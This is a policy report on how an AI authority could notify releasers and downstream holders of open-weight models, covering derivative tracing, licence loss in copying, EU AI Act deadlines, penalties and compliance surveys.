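Converted copies of a model are usually in the account of someone other than its developer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines models without the usual safeguards and finds that other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, in formats that run on cheaper hardware. The average may be different for ordinary models. For one account's 192 models, there were about 1,800 such copies. Some of the copies were on Ollama, a separate service for distributing models, so a notice on Hugging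 Face would not have reached everyone who used them. People who convert models are easier to contact than people who download them, because converters have accounts and often keep the model's original name in the title. Each platform could search for Rui's model by name and message the people who converted it.

Derived models are harder to trace. In the IBM family that Laufer and colleagues traced, a message sent only to the makers of the direct descendants would have missed 88 per cent of the derived models. A platform can trace all of a model's descendants only where developers recorded which model they started from. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found such a record for 29.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face. The share among derived models must be higher, because many of the models without a record are originals with no parent,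 but it is unclear how much higher.

A fine-tuned version may also be safer or more dangerous than Rui's original. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The platform should therefore send fine-tuners a test along with the warning so they can check their own versions.

Researchers have a method for finding many of the applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched public GitHub code for the names of 9,112 popular models and checked that each program loaded the model. It found 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. An authority could run the same search for a single model and post a message in each project's public issue tracker. The search would miss the company in Lyon if its code is private, and the study covered only Python programs.

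That company is worth the most effort to reach. If its photo editor runs on its own servers, it can replace the model for every customer at once, as OpenAI did. Customers can do very little, because they don't know whose model it uses.

### How terms get lost in copying

A warning on Rui's model card may not reach everyone who holds a copy. Licences are a good test, because many of them require anyone who passes on a model to pass on its terms too. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 models with those of the models they came from and found a different licence in 15 per cent of cases, or about 48,000. Most of the changes loosened the terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires people who share modified versions to include the agreement, which bans some uses. When the licence on a derived model changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, two open-source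 licences that contain no such bans.

Model cards also get shorter, with a parent model's card on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards with wording that suggests software generated them.

Developers drop more licence terms when they build applications. Jewitt and colleagues reported in 2025 that 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. In nearly all of these, a project with a permissive licence used a model with a more restrictive one. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Their rules cover the special terms in AI licences, while two older sets of rules, applied to the same links, gave 1.1 and 3.2 per cent. A program that loads a model by name may also contain no copy of it, so a lawyer could dispute that its author is passing the model on. Whether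 or not the licence is broken, somebody who reads only the application's licence will miss any warning or restriction in the model's licence.

In the February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined the most permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8 per cent lacked the text. Large organisations did no better, as only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 well-known publishers had both the text and the notice.

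| Step | What should have been passed on | How often it was |
|---|---|---|
| Model to derived model | The same licence | 85% |
| Model to application | AI-specific terms | 0.4% |
| Model to application | A ban on commercial use | 6.7% |
| Model to application | A duty to keep later versions open | 25.3% |
| Model to application | The copyright notice of a fully documented model | 5.75% |

The first row comes from Laufer and colleagues, the next three from the 2025 study, and the last from the 2026 audit. The rows use different samples and tests, so small differences between them mean little. A developer may also obey terms without copying them. Still, a safety warning would probably do no better than a licence, since developers at least know that a copyright owner could sue them.

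The audit also suggests that whether the full licence text is included depends partly on where the licence is recorded, which platforms can change. On GitHub, where developers conventionally put the licence in its own file, 91.9 per cent of the applications had the full text. On Hugging Face, people usually choose the licence as a label on the card. For a warning to survive copying, a platform needs to give it a fixed place that its copying tools preserve.

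### Safety information and use policies

Many model cards contain little safety information to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It reports that 75.2 per cent had "safety-specific fields" and 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy. The first figure is probably too high, because it seems to be based on keyword counts. The paper also criticises cards for often burying safety information in general text, and says many warn of harmful output without saying what was tested. More popular models did not have better safety documentation.

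Chae and colleagues also doubt that a policy binds anyone if the card merely links to it. An open-source licence grants permission, so it works without the user's agreement. A use policy restricts users, so the releaser generally has to show that they agreed to it or at least had proper notice. US courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that users never had to open. The cases Chae and colleagues cite concern a bookseller's website and a software download, so a court might treat models differently. Some releasers do not even provide the link. Alibaba has published a use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but does not mention it on their cards. Most Qwen models also carry the Apache licence, which grants broad permission without those restrictions.

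This problem affects private terms more than public law, which binds people whether or not they open a link. But people who don't open the link won't learn their duties from it, so Rui's card should state the main duty in its own sentence.

Some releasers write use restrictions into the licence. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found one common family of such licences on 24 per cent of licensed models in January 2024. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report that the share with use restrictions was 12.1 per cent by 2025, although the number of models had grown. They describe tools for checking whether people follow the terms as "severely lacking", and expect small organisations to struggle to find out how others use their models. Rui would have the same trouble checking whether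 his warning had survived.

### Gun plans and encryption code

Governments have had to deal with publishers of files before. In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group led by law student Cody Wilson, posted plans for a 3D-printable plastic gun, which were downloaded more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the US State Department demanded that Wilson take down the plans and nine other files because it believed that publishing them broke arms-export law, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Officials wanted the files removed "from public access immediately" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Online blueprint for 3D gun violates export law US says*) and told Wilson to treat them as export-controlled until they had made a final decision (Techdirt, *Pretending That Instructions To Print A Gun Aren't Out There*, 2013).

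In response to the letter, Wilson removed the files from the group's servers, but Motherboard quoted him as saying that removing them from all public access "might be an impossible standard." Copies remained on a file-hosting service in New Zealand and on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, according to domain-b's *US government orders removal of 3D printer-made gun blueprints from the web*. ABA Journal noted that US authorities had no control over the copies abroad.

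During those two days, people were downloading the plans about 35 times a minute, so each day that officials spent on the letter meant about 50,000 more downloads. They also asked Wilson for something he could not do. An AI authority should ask a releaser to remove the files from the pages the releaser controls and post a warning there. It should contact the hosts of other copies itself.

The US government took a different approach to encryption software, which it also treats as an export. Publishers of encryption source code had to email its web address to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Goodwin (2021). Since 29 March 2021, this requirement has covered only code with "non-standard cryptography". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public code is exempt from the export rules once the publisher has sent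 any required email. The publisher has to send another if the code moves, but not for each update at the same address.

The rule gave officials a list of addresses, and publishers had a reason to send the email because it freed them from much heavier rules. Foundations helped tell developers about the rule. The Apache Software Foundation instructs its projects to check how the rules classify their code, notify the government and inform users, and the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains the duty that remains. It is unclear how many publishers complied, and developers who had never heard of the rule would not have sent the email. The emails also gave officials no way to contact people who had copied the code. The government's decision to drop most of the requirement suggests that it had little use for many of the addresses.

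An AI authority could borrow the idea for the few kinds of model that worry it most. The hosting platform could send the email automatically when somebody uploads such a model, so the releaser would not need to know about the duty. Officials could then write to the releaser within hours.

### Attaching the warning to the file

Several methods might help a warning last longer, although nobody seems to have tested whether they change what people do. The simplest is to put the warning inside the model file. Common formats for weights have room for text, so a copy on a memory stick could still contain Rui's warning. Hardly anyone opens a weights file to read it, so the programs that run models would have to display the text, and the programs that convert them would have to copy it across. An authority could ask the makers of the most popular programs to do this, since there are far fewer of them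 than there are releasers. The warning would help careless users but would not stop hostile ones, because anyone can delete the text.

Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights or the model's output, which may help people recognise a copy under another name. Casper and colleagues report that quantising, fine-tuning or merging models can make existing marks undetectable.

Chae and colleagues suggest information that software can read, with a digital signature, and platform tools that pass it on to derived models. A record for an image generator might look like this:

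> Anyone who offers this model through a page or app in the EU must mark generated pictures so that software can recognise them. This notice was correct on 7 December 2026. The latest version is on the authority's page for image generators.

The date and the reference to the authority's page are essential because the copy may outlast the rule. The signature would let software check that the authority wrote the text, making it harder for fraudsters to attach a false demand for payment.

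Records of which models were derived from which would let a platform alert the owner of every known descendant. Where the records are missing, researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Casper and colleagues explain that doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and that current methods do not work on merged models or when people hide a model's origin. An authority worried about one faulty model has an easier job because it can start with models of the same size and design. It will still make mistakes, so the alert should state that the owner's model "may" be affected and include instructions for checking.

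For an accidental fault, a corrected version is probably the best remedy. If Rui puts it at the old address, programs that always load the latest version will switch without their owners reading anything. Developers who have set their programs to load a particular version will keep the fault until they change that setting. The new version should work at least as well as the old one, and Rui should publish it in the popular converted formats on the same day, because many application developers use those. As Tse and colleagues note, nobody can make downstream developers adopt a repair.

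A corrected version will not help if people want the model because of its fault. Someone who uses Rui's model to undress people will keep the old copy, and a public warning may help others find the file before it is removed. In such cases the authority should first contact hosts and known developers privately, and any public statement should describe the problem without naming the file.

### Before anyone has a copy

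A notice can persuade people to delete, repair or replace their copies of a released model, but it cannot take a copy away from someone who wants to keep it. An authority with a limited budget should therefore spend more on reaching people before they publish dangerous models than on tracing copies afterwards.

Large developers can release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, more people then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Rui could do something similar by giving five people he trusts a week to try to misuse a new model, within the law. A public demonstration page would bring in more testers but might make him the provider of an AI system.

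Some decisions are made before training begins, such as what to leave out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering out dangerous material one of the most durable protections, because later users cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned, although they may be able to teach it. Rui would see a notice on the upload page only after choosing his training pictures, so the makers of fine-tuning software should show the authority's questions when a user starts a project as well as when the program saves the finished model.

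A releaser can also offer an email list for safety updates beside the download button. Requiring an email address to download the model would reach more people but deter some legitimate users, so it makes sense only for riskier models. Even then, the list would miss anyone who got the model from somebody else. The upload page should display a warning before Rui publishes: "Deleting this page later will not delete other people's copies."

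## Deadlines, grace periods and penalties

A warning on the upload page will mean more to a developer who knows when the duty starts to apply and what will happen if they ignore it. Legislators usually set the dates and fines long before anyone plans a communication campaign, but both affect how developers respond. Developers may put off dealing with a rule if its deadline is far away, and a postponement may convince them that it is better to wait. A fine that a large company would barely notice can frighten a hobbyist into giving up.

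### The AI Act's dates

Legislators can make a whole law apply on one date, which is easy to remember, or phase in its duties, which lets developers spread out the work and keeps officials from getting every question at once. The European Union chose to phase in the AI Act, and in July 2026 it moved some of the dates.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, and measures on staff's understanding of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
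| Documentation of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking output, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking output, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification and child abuse tools | None (added in July 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
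| High-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

ACT, the trade association for small developers, tells its members to sort their products into five groups because each group is now on a "different compliance clock". One product can also have several deadlines. Suppose Annelies launched her chat assistant in the spring and sells it to employers for screening job applications. She had to tell users that they were talking to software from 2 August, and mark the text it produces from 2 December. The high-risk rules will apply to her a year after that. If she read only a headline about Europe delaying its AI law, she could easily miss that the first deadline had not moved and the second had moved by only four months.

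Even specialists make mistakes with dates. The explainer that ACT published on 6 August describes the 2 August deadline as "days away", so a member who trusted it would have expected more time to meet a duty that already applied. It also describes the nudification ban as "already in force" while giving December as the date for complying. Lawyers distinguish between the day a law enters into force and the day its duties apply, but few developers do. A notice should therefore give only the date each duty applies.

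### What moving a date does

While the postponement was only a proposal, the consultant Abhishek Sharma advised small firms that use high-risk systems to plan for August 2026 (Sharma, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*). Sharma's reasoning was sound, because a proposal doesn't change the deadline until the Official Journal publishes the final text. The European Parliament and the Council then agreed to move the date, and the publisher had to add a note about the agreement above the article. The note appears just below a subtitle that still describes the deadline as "unchanged".

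The EU's postponement gave firms that had done nothing another 16 months, even though others had followed this advice and prepared early. Some American company owners had already learned that waiting could gain them time, because courts interrupted their deadline for reporting ownership. After a few such cases, a sensible owner may treat every deadline as provisional. Nobody appears to have measured whether the EU's postponement had this effect, or surveyed small firms since July about which dates they think apply.

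The European Commission first proposed linking the start of some high-risk rules to the availability of standards and guidance. That would have been fair to small firms, which could hardly follow standards and guidance before they existed, but officials would have had no date to put in a notice. The final law sets fixed dates, which are much easier to communicate.

An authority that moves a date should write to everyone it told about the old one, and mention what has not moved as well as what has. For Annelies, that takes two sentences:

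> The rules for AI used in hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026. From 2 August 2026, you must still tell users that they are talking to software, and you have until 2 December 2026 to start marking the text it produces.

### Giving people time

Authorities can also delay penalties after a duty starts to apply. Providers of general-purpose models had to follow the AI Act's documentation rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Officials can use a year like that to answer questions and find out which instructions people misread, but the delay achieves little if nobody contacts the developers.

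The extra four months for marking output cover only systems that were on the market before 2 August. This spares developers from reworking a finished product in a hurry, but it also rewards a rushed launch. A company that launched an image generator on 1 August had until December to add marking, while one that launched on 3 August had no extra time. With downloadable models, even after the grace period ends, people will go on using copies that don't mark their output.

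A third method is to give developers a fixed time to fix a violation after they are notified, as California did when it gave app developers 30 days to post a privacy policy. This suits hobbyists best, because they may not hear of a rule until they receive a letter, and a grace period that has already ended by then is no use to them. It is unsuitable for tools that digitally undress people in images, where an authority should ask the publisher to take down the page the same day.

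### Information compared with inspection

A longer deadline helps only those who use the time to prepare. KVK, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, surveyed 651 entrepreneurs in June 2025, when the high-risk deadline was 14 months away (*SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*). Half did not know of the AI Act, and 7 per cent were well informed. Among firms with at least ten staff, 44 per cent expected the Act to affect them, twice the share among smaller firms. Yet only 2 to 3 per cent of all respondents were actively preparing, and more than half had no plans to.

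Some of the firms that did not prepare may not have needed to. Three in ten used tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and KVK says that small firms using generative AI usually have only minor duties. Four in ten did not know whether the Act would affect them, so many could not have judged whether to prepare. The survey covered businesses of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to people who build models. Still, it suggests that firms may not prepare for a law even when they expect it to affect them.

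Economists have studied this gap in field experiments with informal (unregistered) firms. In *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013) compared help with enforcement in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. They assigned 331 firms to receive a brochure and an in-person explanation of how to register. Another 328 were to be offered the same information, free registration and a year of free accounting. A third group of 577 was to be visited by a municipal inspector, who would return if they had no licence. A control group got nothing. Most of the firms were small businesses such as bars, hairdressers and garages.

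State officials had predicted that the brochure would double the registration rate and that the free offer would nearly quadruple it. Neither had any effect on the main form of registration, and only one firm took up the free accountant. The free offer reduced registration under a simpler scheme for the smallest businesses. The government had opened that scheme to more firms just as the campaign began, but the brochure described only the more demanding route. An AI authority could make the same mistake by printing a guide shortly before the law changes.

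Being on the inspectors' list raised registration by only 2 to 4 percentage points, partly because the inspectors found many firms closed or already licensed. But de Andrade and colleagues estimate that each additional inspection raised the chance of getting a municipal licence by 21 to 27 points, or about one extra licence for every four extra inspections. Each inspection took about 73 minutes including travel, so each extra licence took about five hours of an inspector's time.

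In *SME Registration*, De Giorgi and Rahman (2013) tested whether information alone would lead informal firms in Bangladesh to register. The government had moved company registration online, which cut the time it took from 42 days to one. Members of the research team visited firms to explain the benefits and demonstrate each step. The planned sample was about 5,600 firms, half of them to be visited, according to PEDL, a programme that funds research on firms in poorer countries. When the researchers interviewed the firms again about a year later, those they had visited said they knew more about registering, but they were no more likely to have registered. De Giorgi and Rahman concluded that taxes, regulation and a lack of obvious benefits were keeping firms from registering.

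In a later trial in Dhaka, reported in *Small Firms' Formalization* (De Giorgi, Ploenzke and Rahman, 2015), agents hand-delivered a letter from the national tax authority. The letter gave owners 30 days to get a free tax number and warned of a possible inspection and fine. The researchers assigned 817 firms to get the letter and delivered it to 583. About two months later, 3.1 per cent of the treated firms could show a tax card, compared with 0.9 per cent of the controls. Almost all of the effect came from firms with above-average revenue. Only about 1 per cent of the firms had reported a visit from the tax authority before the trial, so many owners may have doubted that an inspector would come.

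Help has worked better elsewhere. DCED's *What do we know about the effectiveness of business registration support* (2017), a review for aid donors, also covers trials in Benin and Malawi.

| Country | What firms were offered | Effect on registration |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Information | None |
| Brazil | Information, free registration and an accountant | None on the main form |
| Brazil | An additional inspection | 21 to 27 points higher |
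| Bangladesh | Information | None |
| Bangladesh | Letter threatening a fine | 3.1%, against 0.9% of controls |
| Benin | Personal visit and help with the forms | 9.6% registered |
| Benin | The same, with training, banking and tax help | 16.3% registered |
| Malawi | Free help with business registration, separate from tax | 75% registered |

The high figure for Malawi is the most useful for judging how far these results apply to AI. Owners there could get a business certificate without registering for tax, and most did. Offering help with tax registration had little effect. Information will not persuade people to do something that leaves them worse off, and *Entry Regulation and the Formalization of Microenterprises in Developing Countries* (Bruhn and McKenzie, 2014) concludes from a review of the evidence that most informal firms do not seem to gain from registering.

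Some AI duties resemble the Malawian certificate. If Annelies can add marking in an afternoon and her clients do not mind, an explanation may be enough, as it was for many of the German website owners. A filter that drives away an image tool's paying users is more like a tax, because the publisher keeps losing money after installing it. An authority should budget from the start for inspections to enforce duties of that kind. It can test a public web page from the office, so each inspection should cost less than inspecting a bar in Belo Horizonte. But closures may not last any longer than they did in Brazil, where researchers found that some of the firms inspectors had closed were open again, because the publisher of a banned tool can upload it somewhere else.

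### Lower fines for small firms

De Giorgi and colleagues describe an owner's decision as a comparison of costs and benefits. In simplified form, a firm complies if

change in profit + (chance of punishment × penalty) ≥ cost of complying + later taxes and duties.

A brochure only makes it easier to find out how to comply. An inspection raises the chance of punishment, and a legislature can raise the penalty.

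The AI Act keeps penalties low for small firms. Under Article 99, the maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company the higher figure applies, and for a small or medium-sized firm the lower one. If Annelies turns over €200,000 a year, her maximum is €6,000. Suppose one official checks 1,700 of 10,000 publishers each year. Even if every offender got the maximum fine, the expected penalty for Annelies would be

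0.17 × €6,000 = €1,020 a year.

That would justify a day or two of work, but not the loss of a good client. Read literally, the rule might set the maximum fine for a start-up with no turnover at zero. The lower limit is still right for paperwork mistakes, because a single one should not ruin a five-person firm. For dangerous tools, an order to take the system off the market will usually matter more than the fine.

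A notice to a small firm should state the maximum fine for a firm of its size. If it mentions only the €15 million, Annelies will fear a fine 2,500 times larger than any she could get.

### Whether firms notice other people's penalties

The formula assumes that owners have some idea of the risk. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested this with eight environmental cases that US officials had publicised in 2000. In one case, a vice-president of a Denver metal-plating firm received a 12-month sentence after 56 warnings in ten years. The researchers telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 businesses in the same industries and areas as the cases.

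Only 42 per cent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry when an interviewer described it. But 89 per cent could remember some company paying a fine, and 63 per cent said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their existing programme, though about a third had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that the case described in the interview had prompted 10 to 20 per cent of firms to act.

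The respondents were poor judges of risk. The typical respondent could recall eight fines nationwide over the past year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year. Most also greatly underestimated the fine paid by the offender in their industry. Respondents who thought detection or a fine was more likely were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues suggest that firms mainly take news of a penalty as a reminder to check their own procedures and as reassurance that competitors who cheat get caught.

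These are firms' own accounts, and each firm had somebody in charge of compliance. A small AI developer has nobody in that job and will probably hear of fewer cases. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), a companion study based on interviews, found that steady inspection over time mattered far more than individual cases, and that small firms worried about enforcement more than large ones did.

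An authority also has to publicise its cases, because news of them does not spread far by itself. Firms in Belo Horizonte did not notice about half of the inspections next door, and in Dhaka the neighbours of firms that got the tax letter were no more likely to register. People in the American survey remembered what an offender had done slightly better than the penalty. A report on an AI case should therefore start with the fault and explain how the developer could have avoided it. Rui learns more from "The publisher had no filter for requests to undress people" than from the size of the fine, because he can check his own page for the same fault.

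### When a notice creates the liability

In 1975, Congress gave the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the power to seek civil penalties for some unfair or deceptive practices, after critics complained that the agency's orders cost offenders nothing (FTC (2021)). The agency must prove that it had already condemned the practice in a written decision against someone (settlements do not count) and that the company knew the practice was unlawful. A notice from the agency can help establish that knowledge.

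To establish that knowledge, the agency sends a "notice of penalty offenses", which lists the practices it has condemned. In October 2021 it sent one about misleading endorsements, such as fake reviews, to more than 700 companies. It had not reviewed their advertising and did not accuse them of anything. But according to the FTC, each recipient now had "actual knowledge" and risked a penalty for every later violation. By February 2026 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). If a court counted 100 fake reviews as separate violations, the maximum would be $5.3 million.

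The agency announced its first case based on these notices in November 2022, against DK Automation, which had allegedly received a notice and then promised "big returns" from cryptocurrency and other schemes. The proposed order was for $53 million, reduced to $2.6 million because the defendants could not pay the full amount. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2022) notes that the agency had several other legal routes to the money, so the defendants had little reason to contest the one based on the notices. The case therefore did little to test the agency's penalty offense authority. FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Resurrects Its Penalty Offense Authority in a Big Way* says that the standard for proving actual knowledge is high.

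A company that never gets the notice is harder to penalise under this power, so a firm that cares only about its legal risk has a reason to feel relieved and to leave the next official letter unopened. The FTC told such companies that their reaction should not be "Whew!", and good advertisers will take that advice. Rui could avoid notices more easily than a retailer with a registered office, by signing up with an email address he never reads. If his lawyer told him that knowing the rule would make him liable, he might also avoid the help desk and the authority's newsletter.

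An AI authority could reduce this incentive by making early contact an advantage. The basic duty should apply whether or not anyone has received a notice, as it does under the AI Act. The notice could then start a repair period during which the authority will not seek a fine, so people would benefit from opening it. A higher penalty could still apply to someone who ignores the notice after that period. A hosting platform could help prove that an uploader knew the rule by recording that they saw it before publishing, since Rui could avoid seeing it there only by not uploading.

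The American model would also be slow to copy in full, because it depends on decisions in contested cases, and an authority enforcing a new AI law has few or none.

### People who stop publishing

Penalties can also go too far and lead people to close a service rather than change it. When the UK's Online Safety Act took effect, some small forums closed or blocked British visitors. In the German experiment, about a third of the website owners who complied did so by removing the software, which was often no loss. But a forum that closes loses its conversations and its members, who may never gather anywhere else.

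Volunteers give up easily because they earn nothing from publishing to weigh against the risk of a fine. Suppose an unpaid releaser reads that the maximum fine is €15 million and guesses that the chance of getting it is one in 10,000. The expected penalty is then €1,500, which is a lot to pay for a hobby. The guess is almost certainly far too high, because no sensible authority would fine a careful hobbyist anything like the maximum, but the releaser can't learn that from a notice that gives only the maximum.

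Ofcom tells small services that fear having to close that this is unlikely to be necessary. The heaviest duties fall on the largest and riskiest services, and Ofcom says it will act against small, low-risk ones only where that is proportionate. It says it is "not setting out to penalise" those that try to comply in good faith. This is the right message, but Ofcom promises a chance to put things right only "in most cases". A cautious volunteer who runs a forum may notice that qualification and close it anyway. Authorities should make a firmer promise where they can honestly do so, such as a written warning before any fine for a first paperwork mistake.

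Blocking a country makes even less sense for open-weight models than for forums. A forum's owner runs the server and can keep most British visitors out. But if Rui blocked EU downloads, people elsewhere could re-upload his model without the block, and Europeans would get it without his model card or warnings.

Some withdrawals are a success, as when the publisher of a tool that digitally undresses people reads about the ban and deletes it. An authority needs to reassure people with lawful models who hesitate to publish, like the few open-source volunteers who thought of stopping because of the Cyber Resilience Act. For them, a notice should describe the most likely consequence of an honest mistake before the worst one: "If we find a problem with your model card, we will write to you and give you 30 days to correct it."

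## Measuring whether the message arrived

An authority that sends notices like these can count how many people it reached, how many have heard of the rule, how many know that it applies to them, and how many comply. The number reached is the easiest to collect and the least useful. For example, an email that persuades 2 per cent of 10,000 publishers produces 200 corrected models, while phone calls that persuade half of 500 publishers produce 250.

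### Ofcom's survey of 125 online services

For Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026), a research firm asked employees of 125 online services what they knew about the UK's Online Safety Act and what they had done about it. The firm collected the answers between February and April 2026, and Ofcom published the results in September. The Act covers more than 100,000 services, so fewer than one in 800 took part.

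| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had heard of the Act before the survey | 87% |
| Thought it covered their service | 80% |
| Thought it did not | 9% |
| Were unsure whether it did | 11% |
| Found the requirements difficult to understand | 46% |
| Had assessed the risk of illegal content | 67% |
| Had assessed whether children were likely to use the service | 53% |
| Had mostly or fully implemented the Act's safety measures | 59% |

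Some respondents probably overestimated how much they had done. The Act requires the services it covers to do both assessments, yet more respondents said they had mostly or fully implemented its measures than said they had done the assessment about children. At least 6 per cent must therefore have made the first claim but not the second. A few may not have known that a colleague had done the assessment, and others could have "mostly" implemented the measures without doing it.

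Ofcom's questionnaire described the Act in two sentences, mentioning "social media platforms, websites, and online services", and then asked respondents whether it covered their service. The 80 per cent who said yes therefore include people who worked out the answer on the spot. Respondents had already passed a screening for the main features that bring a service under the Act, so most of the 9 per cent who said no were probably wrong.

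The 87 per cent is almost certainly too high for online services in general because of how the researchers recruited respondents. They listed apps and websites, matched them to companies on LinkedIn, and individually contacted employees with suitable job titles. Only people who said they were responsible for online safety could take the main survey, and those people are especially likely to have heard of the Online Safety Act. This method would miss a volunteer who runs a cycling forum in the evenings, with no company page or job title.

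Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 services have somebody responsible for online safety, and 87 per cent of those people know of the Act. If only 30 per cent of the other 95,000 owners do, overall awareness is

(0.87 × 5,000 + 0.30 × 95,000) ÷ 100,000 = 33 per cent.

Interviewing 1,000 people recruited the same way would still give an answer near 87 per cent.

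Ofcom warns against treating the survey results as representative. It wanted to hear from a variety of services, so it set minimum numbers for each size of company and did not weight the results to match the real mix. It adds that services with doubts about their own compliance may have declined to take part or left things out, and that the survey cannot measure compliance. The 46 per cent is still useful to anyone writing guidance, because if nearly half of the people whose job includes online safety find the requirements difficult, volunteers are unlikely to find them easier.

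A better sample is drawn at random from a list that includes small organisations. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes this approach and points out that surveys that exclude the smallest firms miss the overwhelming majority of businesses. For the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, the research company Ipsos bought a commercial list because it included firms too small to appear in the tax registers. No such list would include Rui, but a hosting platform could draw a random sample of the accounts that have published a model.

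### How many people to ask

Even a random sample varies by luck, so an authority has to know how large a change between two surveys must be before it means anything. In the Linux Foundation's surveys about the Cyber Resilience Act, the share of people unfamiliar with the law was 62 per cent of 685 respondents in 2025 and 66 per cent of 843 in 2026. The standard error is a measure of how much such a difference typically varies by chance:

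√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 685 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 843) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Here that would be 4.9 points, and the rise was only 4. If nothing had changed, two random samples of this size would still differ by 4 points or more about one time in ten.

One answer did change by more than that. The share who were "not familiar at all" rose from 36 to 42 per cent, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. But the formula assumes that both surveys picked people at random, and neither did. Lawson suggests that the second survey reached further into new audiences, which could explain the whole rise without any developer having forgotten anything, and a significance test cannot rule that out.

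An authority planning a campaign can turn the calculation round and work out how many people it needs to ask. Suppose 34 per cent of developers are at least somewhat familiar with a rule, as in the 2026 survey, and the authority hopes to raise this to 44 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a change where there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). Those choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

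n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.44 × 0.56) ÷ 0.10² = 369.

It therefore needs about 370 people in each survey. To detect a rise of 5 points, it would need about 1,450 in each. Two surveys of Ofcom's size could reliably detect only a rise of about 17 points or more.

The second survey should go to different people, because respondents learn from taking the first one. Ofcom's respondents read a description of the Act and could ask for a link to more information, so they are no longer typical of people who have never heard from the regulator.

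### Searching public pages

An authority can check what developers publish instead of relying on their answers to a questionnaire. It can use software to search millions of model cards, as the Passau researchers did when they looked for mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face. This method works best when a rule requires something to be visible in a known place.

The AI Act requires providers to publish a training-data summary alongside the model but does not fix where, so it could appear in a model card, a legal page or a technical report. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, checked all of these and also used search engines and AI search tools. By January 2026 they had found four summaries, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A missing summary was not necessarily a breach, because providers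 have until August 2027 for models released before August 2025. The researchers also found a Microsoft document that resembled the official template but lacked its title, and they could not tell whether the company meant it as a summary.

A program that only checks whether a document exists would give a good one and a bad one the same score. Blankvoort and colleagues graded all five documents against up to 242 questions. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's got a D and an F. When asked whether public data went into the model, Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information.

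Silence is harder still to interpret when the people bound by a rule decide for themselves whether it applies. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly audit for race and gender bias and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

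- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It notifies applicants by email or post.
- It has put the documents where they are hard to find.

More publicity would help mainly with the second of these. The researchers could count employers that had complied but could not call any of the rest non-compliant, a situation they named "null compliance". An authority can partly avoid it by asking everyone for a one-line answer, with those who think they are exempt completing the sentence "This rule does not apply to my model because…". The authority could also use the wrong reasons people give to identify which part of the notice to rewrite.

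Searching public models misses some of the ways developers respond to a rule. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that some owners may have restricted access to their models to comply, and the researchers' search could not examine those models. A search also cannot find a copyright policy kept on a laptop or a model that a developer decided not to publish. To learn about these, the authority has to ask a random sample of developers to show their records.

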